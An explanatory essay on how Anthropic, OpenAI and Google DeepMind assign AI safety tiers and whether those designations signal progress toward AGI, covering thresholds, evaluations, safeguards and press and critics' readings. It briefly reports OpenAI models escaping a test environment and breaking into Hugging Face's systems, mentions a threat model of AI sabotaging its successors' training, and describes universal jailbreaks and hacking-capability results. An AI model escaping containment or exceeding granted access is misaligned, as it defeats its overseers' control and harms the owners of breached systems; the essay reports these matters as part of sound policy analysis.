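# What AI Safety Level Activations and High-Risk Designations Say About Progress Toward AGI

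## What the safety tiers are and which models have reached them

AI safety tiers are categories of danger that developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models use to decide how much protection a model needs. Each developer publishes a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and announces when a model has reached a tier or may have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made such announcements since May 2025, covering weapons, hacking and, in Anthropic's case, the automation of AI research. Forecasters, journalists and lawmakers often treat these announcements as signs of how close the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). How much can we learn about progress toward AGI from a company's statement that its model has reached a tier?

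Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions count only economically valuable work, and some set the bar at expert performance instead of that of a typical adult. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it can do everything a person can.

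"Levels of AGI", a scale proposed by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, grades a system's general ability by how well it performs against skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. A risk tier instead concerns a single kind of harm. A model could in principle cross a biological tier while remaining poor at most office work. A very capable general model could also stay below that tier if its developers had kept the relevant knowledge out of its training.

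### How a company decides

A tier decision starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause a catastrophe with an AI model's help and how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with an undergraduate science degree or similar want to make a weapon that already exists. In the second, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs wants to develop a new weapon, and without AI help would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The danger can also come from the AI system itself, which might, for instance, sabotage the training of its successors while working inside an AI company.

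The company then writes down a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for the threat to become serious. For the graduates, the model would have to give significant help in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. For the well-funded team, it would have to replace the missing specialist at every stage from design to dissemination. Both thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Uplift has to be measured against a baseline, and for the specialist case Anthropic suggests a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023.

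Thresholds of this sort are written in words, so evaluators have to judge what numerical test results imply about whether a model has reached them. The evaluations meant to inform that judgment include automated question sets, simulated tasks, sessions in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model, and trials that compare people working with and without it. Evaluators also have to draw out the model's full abilities. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for this, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. In October 2024, the company stopped fixing the decisive tests in advance, saying they might miss new risks or trigger too early. It instead asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

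At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk assessment, and outside reviewers may comment on it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The assessments can involve long arguments and subjective judgment. The part on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes from specific pathways to harm through eight numbered claims to an overall assessment of risk. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

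The company may conclude that the model has the capability, that it clearly lacks it, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Frameworks usually put inconclusive cases in the higher tier. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 let the company keep a model under its existing safeguards only if the model was sufficiently far from every threshold. A model that might be close therefore got the stronger safeguards, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Because of such precautionary designations, two models with the same label can have quite different evidence behind them.

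The purpose of the procedure is to put safeguards in place, both against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. When Anthropic moved Claude Opus 4 to AI Safety Level 3, the misuse safeguards were mainly classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers in real time. They blocked only a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The security safeguards included more than 100 controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a large file, a thief copying them would set off an alarm before finishing. None of these safeguards restricts what the model can do in ordinary work.

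### Three frameworks

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) at first described both models and protections, but since October 2024 they have referred only to sets of safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research institute GovAI, explains that the older policy paired capability levels with the mitigations needed to keep risk acceptable. A rewrite in February 2026 loosened that pairing, and Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The July 2026 version has four thresholds, including the two weapons thresholds above, which Anthropic abbreviates as CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel ones), and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

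The remaining one is an AI research threshold, meaning a tier that depends on how far AI automates or speeds up AI research and development. Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases:

- Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- The company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The doubling must be plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster acceleration.

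"Doubling" here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would give in two. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year brings about an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability tiers, High and Critical, which the company defines separately for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. Roughly, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. The framework calls for safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected,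 critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), with separate ones for areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and machine-learning research. The company also sets an alert threshold below each CCL, a stage that the other two companies do not announce in the same way. A model that reaches the alert threshold may be close enough to reach the CCL before the next round of tests. An early-warning alert is therefore a signal for the company to prepare its mitigations and does not mean that the model has reached the CCL.

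### The announcements so far

The companies distinguish between judging that a model has a capability and treating it as if it does. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other tools, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence of the capability. It used similar language in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities and falls short of CB-2, though with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that it "treats" that model as having CB-1 capabilities, a slightly weaker statement.

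In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had determined it met the AI research threshold. According to the passage quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

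The table lists the main events from May 2025 to early December 2026. "Not ruled out" marks a precautionary designation, and "alert only" marks a Google DeepMind warning below the CCL.

| Date | Company | Model | Domain | Tier or alert | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Not ruled out |
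| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity | Early warning for Cyber Uplift 1 | Alert only |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Not ruled out |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Early warning for CBRN Uplift 1 | Alert only |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High (first model in this domain) | Not ruled out |
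| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical (first model at this tier) | Shown in tests |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 | Judged present |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 | Treated as present |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | No single model | AI research and development | AI research threshold | Expected, not observed in current models |

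According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company said that Astra might reach the Critical tier, later confirmed that it had, and released the model two days after that.

What counts as reaching a tier can be unclear. The day before its November filing, Anthropic published a system card for another model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the AI research threshold. The two documents are compatible, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected pace, but the case is awkward for forecasters. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has a question on whether Anthropic will formally announce a next-tier determination, or activate equivalent safeguards, before 21 May 2027. FutureSearch treats the November filing as a strong precursor that does not settle the question by itself.

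People who agree on every row of the table still disagree about what it implies for AGI, and there are four main views. Some think the announcements show AGI getting closer, because a model needs broad and growing ability to cross these thresholds. Others think they report only a narrow hazard, often with some added caution. More sceptical readers think they reveal more about the companies, their policies and their incentives than about AI. A fourth group thinks only the AI research tiers, not the weapons and hacking tiers, bear on when AGI will arrive, because they concern whether AI is speeding up its own development.

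## The view that tier announcements show AGI getting closer

One argument for reading the announcements as progress toward AGI is that companies described certain dangerous abilities before any model had them, and models then acquired those abilities one after another. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it had first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, "well before models approached" such capabilities, because it wanted a guide for identifying progress. OpenAI was explaining its new safeguards and drew no conclusion about AGI, but a forecaster can use this sequence as evidence that AGI is getting closer. Developers may train a model toward a popular benchmark and can choose the best-looking results to present at launch, but they have less freedom with a description they published years earlier.

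Models have also reached the tiers in quick succession. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated one Critical about seven months later. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all raised warnings about chemical and biological weapons within about ten weeks. One company might have been unusually cautious or keen on publicity, but three companies, each with its own staff and tests, are less likely to have all erred in the same direction. Still, each could see the others' announcements, and none had shown that its model could do what the threshold describes.

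Many of the tests require skills that are useful well beyond weapons and hacking. For one of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures they had used and added realistic mistakes. The model had to work out what had gone wrong. Astra scored 48% on 156 such questions, compared with 36% for an expert at the 80th percentile. Breaking into a well-defended system takes planning, persistence and the ability to recover from dead ends without help, which employers would also want from an AI system doing office work.

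At least one outlet drew a conclusion about general AI progress from a tier activation. *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries*, an article on the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim, called Anthropic's ASL-3 activation "a watershed moment" that validated long-held concerns about where powerful AI was heading. It ended with the sentence "The age of powerful AI is here," though "powerful AI" is a looser term than AGI. Techzim also had other evidence, including the model's coding scores and its seven hours of unaided work on a programming job.

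### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical designation

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra best fits this view, because the company announced its highest cybersecurity tier and its president spoke of AGI within the same week. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It was already under pressure because in July other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

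On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking tasks.

A model counts as Critical if it can do either of two things against hardened (well-protected) systems. It can build attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity ("zero-day" exploits), or it can carry out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the zero-day condition. The evidence came from automated benchmarks and expert-run tests. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using results from the system card and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

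| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, with recently disclosed flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws in a wider range of software into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without seeing their source code (one attempt) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
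| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software of the kind OpenAI uses in its internal systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks, because the flaws in it were already public and Astra may have seen them in training. In one example OpenAI gives, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built the June–August version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored far below 100% on this version, but about seven times as high as Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

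The expert-led tests match the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI's security staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to compromise the program. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but only against a build that lacked some of the released product's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

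Irregular, an outside security lab, ran the FrontierCyber test and got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Both conditions for Critical require hardened targets, so the decision depended partly on which targets OpenAI counted as hardened.

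This weakens the argument from thresholds written in advance. OpenAI settled on a description early but chose the tests much later. By the time it assessed Astra, it had retired the tests it had used for the High tier in cybersecurity because models had become so good at them. The descriptions can change as well. Anthropic has rewritten its policy more than once, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been rewriting its own since the Hugging Face breach. A tier announcement therefore gives a forecaster a new judgment about whether a new model fits an older description. The judgment about Astra is well supported, because the attacks worked against software that people were using.

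### What Brockman said

At a press briefing on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people could reasonably call GPT-6 Astra the first AGI model, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports his prediction that people asked in a couple of years when AGI was created will answer "about this time". He added, "I think it might be about this model." NDTV quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

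These statements vary in strength, and Brockman qualified them. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra met their definition. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes the report of this exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, then dismisses the AGI claim as marketing. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) points out that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was close.

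Brockman based the AGI claim mainly on computer use, meaning that Astra can work through spreadsheets, forms and websites as a person would, often much faster. He also cited its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether a model can cope with unfamiliar situations. These reasons had little to do with hacking, and although the Critical designation and the AGI claim came at the same time, he did not infer one from the other. Anyone who wants to connect them has to supply the argument, presumably that the same gains in planning and long autonomous work explain both.

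### How Astra compared on broader tests

At launch, Astra did not lead the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of benchmarks. If the Critical designation marked a step toward AGI, one might expect Astra to have stood out on general measures like this one too. The table in OpenAI's own launch post gives Astra 61.2, behind three Claude models: Fable 5.1 at 65.7, Opus 5 at 63.1 and Fable 5 at 62.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High in cybersecurity, was just behind at 60.9.

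Astra's ranking rose within days because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in its index. On 4 September it dropped a science exam that had become too easy for the best models and added harder tests of office work and document reading. Claude Fable 5.1 still led, with Astra second and now 4 points above Sol. The next revision added a harder test of command-line work and a new test of business workflows. Astra had the top score on both and drew level with Fable 5.1 at 53, with Sol at 47. Across the two revisions, the same model went from trailing three rivals to sharing first place, and its lead over Sol, its predecessor, grew from 0.3 points to 6.

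Astra was not clearly ahead of every other model on any of these versions. This is evidence against calling it the first AGI, but it weakens the wider argument less, because that argument is about the whole field. Several models from two companies had similar scores near the top, and Artificial Analysis had to replace tests that had become too easy for models. Both facts are consistent with fast general progress, but a forecaster could have seen that progress in the index without knowing the tier.

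Astra's results were uneven on tests closer to common definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the company has a benchmark for such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that OpenAI had left GDPval out of the launch materials. On Artificial Analysis's own version of the benchmark, which uses chess-style ratings, Astra scored about 45 points below Sol while taking roughly half as many steps per task.

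Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. Forlini reports that it scored 66% with the benchmark's standard harness, still more than double Claude Opus 5's 30%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, called the result meaningful progress toward generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

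The results in OpenAI's other risk domains also fit this view poorly. The company kept Astra at High in biology, where Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 on one of its tests for the Critical tier. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI judged that Astra did not reach even High. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, some of which had taken staff days to fix, but that was below the company's indicative threshold. The tiers may not be equally demanding across domains, so a model could improve in every domain and reach a higher tier in only one. Even so, a jump in hacking ability with almost no change on a biology test is hard to explain by general ability alone.

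### How the press covered the tiers

Few reporters inferred from a tier announcement that AGI was getting closer. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, Crouse (2025) reported in the TechRepublic article *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Claude Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold and that the company was acting because it could not rule out the danger. The article covers the new filters and the protections against theft but does not mention AGI. Techzim, working from the same announcement, was the exception in describing the start of a new age.

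Some coverage of Astra was just as narrow. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* discusses what the model can break into, how OpenAI restricts it and why its reasoning has become harder to monitor, but does not mention AGI.

Most of the general launch stories reported the AGI claim and the Critical designation separately. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* gave Brockman's remarks first and mentioned the designation later, in a summary of earlier news. The Next Web also opened with AGI, then discussed the tier when asking whether any government had cleared the model for release. None had, since neither the United States nor the European Union requires it. In Fortune, Forlini linked the AGI remarks to computer use, as Brockman had, and covered the tier in a separate passage on safeguards. VentureBeat's *'Welcome to the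 AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) tested the AGI claim against computer use and ARC-AGI-3. TechSpot was more doubtful, citing Astra's rank behind several Claude models as a sign that the age of AGI might not have arrived, and it treated the cybersecurity tier as a separate milestone.

TechRepublic came closest to linking a tier announcement to AGI. Its 2025 article on ASL-3 had not mentioned AGI, but its article after Brockman's briefing made AGI the main question. It listed Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, along with its scores in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3, among the numbers that "back some of that confidence". TechRepublic also warned that test configurations can change such results a great deal, and asked how much Astra proved about AGI. The support it cited for the AGI claim came from benchmark scores, not the tier itself, and ExploitBench was the one hacking score that OpenAI had said might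 be inflated.

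## The view that they report a narrow hazard and a precaution

Reporters who covered the tiers without mentioning AGI were following the companies' own account of what a tier means. A developer that raises a tier announces that it can no longer confidently rule out one kind of harm and has turned on safeguards against it. Neither statement is about how close the model comes to matching people across most cognitive tasks. Outside the companies, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, takes this view in its article *Risky Business*. The article praised OpenAI for putting ChatGPT agent in the High tier "even without definitive evidence of risk" and held up the decision as a model for other developers.

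### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether the model would need them. Earlier in 2025, the company tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged it far enough below the weapons threshold to stay under ASL-2, the baseline safeguards it had used until then. But the model had improved in every domain, and people who used it did somewhat better on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic wrote in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

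According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not established by release that the protections were needed. It wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary, and it expected to keep adjusting them. Part of the May announcement was not new, since readers of the system card from about three months earlier could have expected it.

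On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed those protections. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, concerned people with a basic technical background, as CB-1 does today, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) placed uncertain cases in the higher tier. It also required a margin for future improvements, so a model counted as safely below the threshold only if it was unlikely to reach it without surprising advances in methods for improving finished models.

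The design of the tests also made a firm answer unlikely. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, where a poor score shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, where a good score shows that it has crossed the threshold. Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually involve trials with people and are harder to run. A model that does well on a rule-out test may still be below the threshold, but the company can no longer use that test to show that it is.

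Opus 4's results were borderline. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the capability, one above 80% as a sign of it, and anything in between as a reason for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte saw substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. In a trial, the uplift it gave human participants was just under the level Anthropic considered acceptable, too close for the company to rule out the capability.

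Claude Sonnet 4 launched the same day under ASL-2, although it was generally more capable than its predecessor. Its scores of 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks did not rule out the capability for Sonnet 4 either. Anthropic relied on the wider evidence, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. The company therefore judged each model individually rather than applying ASL-3 to every model with an uncertain test result.

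Anthropic also ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. The ASL-4 weapons threshold was substantial help to state programmes that already have expert teams. Opus 4 did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests of creative biology and short computational tasks, and could not complete them consistently even with specialised tools. The activation therefore came with an upper limit on what Anthropic thought the model could do, which accounts that call it a "watershed moment" tend to leave out.

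### What the safeguards covered

The new misuse safeguards covered only extended, end-to-end help with these four kinds of weapons, and only where the help went beyond what people could already do without a language model. Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections across many questions. It did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up.

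In practice the scope was narrower still, because the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not test the model for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks itself, and relied on British and American government bodies instead. ASL-3's security measures were meant to stop sophisticated non-state groups from stealing the model's weights, whereas ASL-2's were designed to stop opportunistic thieves.

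The decision was also reversible. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. This is a good argument for the precautionary reading, because the tier could have gone up and come down again without any change in the model's capabilities.

### OpenAI's High designation in biology

OpenAI made a similar decision eight weeks later about ChatGPT agent, which combined two existing products, one for multi-step research and one for operating a web browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give a beginner real help toward causing severe biological harm, the ability that defines High. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the tier, and the company believed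 that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together move a model into it.

ChatGPT agent's test results were not much better than those of earlier models. It was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found it roughly level with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks that did not require finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that did require this, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. The two models performed about equally at hacking, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High in that domain.

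OpenAI also gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a version of the model that had its refusals removed. The experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, and that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. The High designation is defined by what the model can do for a beginner, who would still need laboratory skills and the judgment to notice such errors.

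OpenAI's staff defended the decision by pointing to the harm that could follow if they were wrong. One of them, quoted by Fortune (2025), could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". By that reasoning, even a modest chance of very large harm is enough to raise the tier. The decision therefore depends on both the model's abilities and the severity of the possible harm, and only the abilities bear on AGI.

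A short news item can easily omit this caution. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI had chosen the tier because the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI used those words in a sentence saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

### How later models inherited the labels

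Once one model had the label, its successors mostly received it by comparison. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and repeated the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word. More than a year later, OpenAI still applied the tier to GPT-6 Astra as a precaution and said that laboratory studies with people might change its assessment.

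Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. On one of them, a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. It passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI does this because a model trained to decline dangerous questions may know more than its answers show. This is a sensible way to set an upper bound for safety purposes, but a forecaster who treated 90% as a measure of ability would overestimate the model.

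Anthropic's later designations follow a similar pattern. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in its public summary, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" this threshold. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having the capability because the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as having it. The table entry "judged present" for Mythos 5.1 is therefore closer to a precaution than the system card's wording suggests.

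By October 2026, the label also applied to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model built for high-volume work. Because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic gave it only automated tests in this area, with no expert sessions or human trials. It scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, which had the same safeguards.

If each new model gets the label because it resembles one that already has it, the number of labelled models can grow without anyone demonstrating the capability. A forecaster who treated each designation as separate evidence would count much of the same uncertainty more than once. The later announcements do show that models kept at least the abilities that worried the companies in 2025, and that smaller models were acquiring them too.

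### What "narrow" leaves out

Even if the hazard is narrow, the improvements that bring a model close to it are often broad. Anthropic's automated tests of Opus 4 showed gains in using tools and carrying out long sequences of steps, but mixed results on knowledge of dangerous biology. ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 came from searching widely and combining the results, which is also what customers wanted it for. A single training run can make a model better at programming, research and planning, and some of that improvement will show up in the weapons tests.

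Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated general progress as a reason to test for specific hazards. The company ran its full set of threshold tests when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that standard if it had either improved on automated tests in risky domains by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it, or accumulated six months of improvements from further training and better ways of drawing out its abilities. Either could result from general progress, without any special effort in biology.

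General improvement does not increase every hazard at the same rate. Sonnet 4 improved on its predecessor but stayed at ASL-2, and ChatGPT agent improved at research but not at hacking. "Narrow" accurately describes the harm a company is worried about and the requests it blocks. But the designation is still related to general progress, since in both 2025 cases the companies' own evidence included abilities that are useful in almost every field.

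### When a company can show the capability

Precaution explains why a company would raise a tier on weak evidence, but not why it became less confident that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic was satisfied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below it, but a few months later could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached it, partly because Opus 4 performed better. A "not ruled out" finding is therefore some evidence of a model's ability, even when the company adds that it has not shown that the model has the capability in question.

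Another reason is that tests become too easy as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models could pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, and that the science of evaluation was not good enough to settle whether they had crossed the threshold. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that pre-set capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. A company can enter this zone because its model has become dangerous or because its tests have become too easy, and its announcement may look much the same in either case.

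In cybersecurity, a company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can test for it by letting the model attack real software under supervision. OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed Critical designation in less than four weeks, and precaution no longer adequately explains that designation. For a forecaster, the designation is evidence of what the model can do, though it leaves open how far the skill extends.

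Biology has no comparable test, because nobody can responsibly ask a group of novices to try to build a weapon. Companies instead use written plans, questions about laboratory work and harmless experiments, and Anthropic has said it is unsure how uplift in these tests translates to the real world. Experts also disagree about how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. A biological designation could therefore remain precautionary for years, even if the models became much more dangerous. Without definitive evidence, these announcements don't prove that models have a new ability, but the lack of such evidence only weakly suggests that they don't.

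## The view that they say more about the companies than about AI

If a company can raise a tier without showing that its model has the capability, it has some freedom over when to do so, and sceptics suspect that it uses this freedom in its own interest. Critics of AI hype think companies exaggerate how dangerous their models are, either to advertise them or to obtain regulation that suits them. Many safety advocates think the dangers are real, and complain that companies loosen their thresholds and promises when these become inconvenient. The first criticism implies that companies announce too much and the second that they announce too little or too late, so a forecaster would have to correct for them in opposite directions.

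### The charges of hype and regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

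Sacks was responding to a post by Clark, not to a tier announcement, but critics soon made the same complaint about a particular model. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a public release. Small (2026) reported that critics, including Sacks, saw the warning as a ploy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman was talking about a competitor, and within months OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. In July, Crilly's *Security expert* (2026) reported a security specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings were "pure hype" and described the company as presenting itself as the only AI developer that people could trust.

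*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this charge: companies want to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only large firms can meet. The first version depends on customers reasoning much as the AGI optimists do, because a warning about weapons or hacking works as an advertisement only if people infer that a model this dangerous must also be good at ordinary work.

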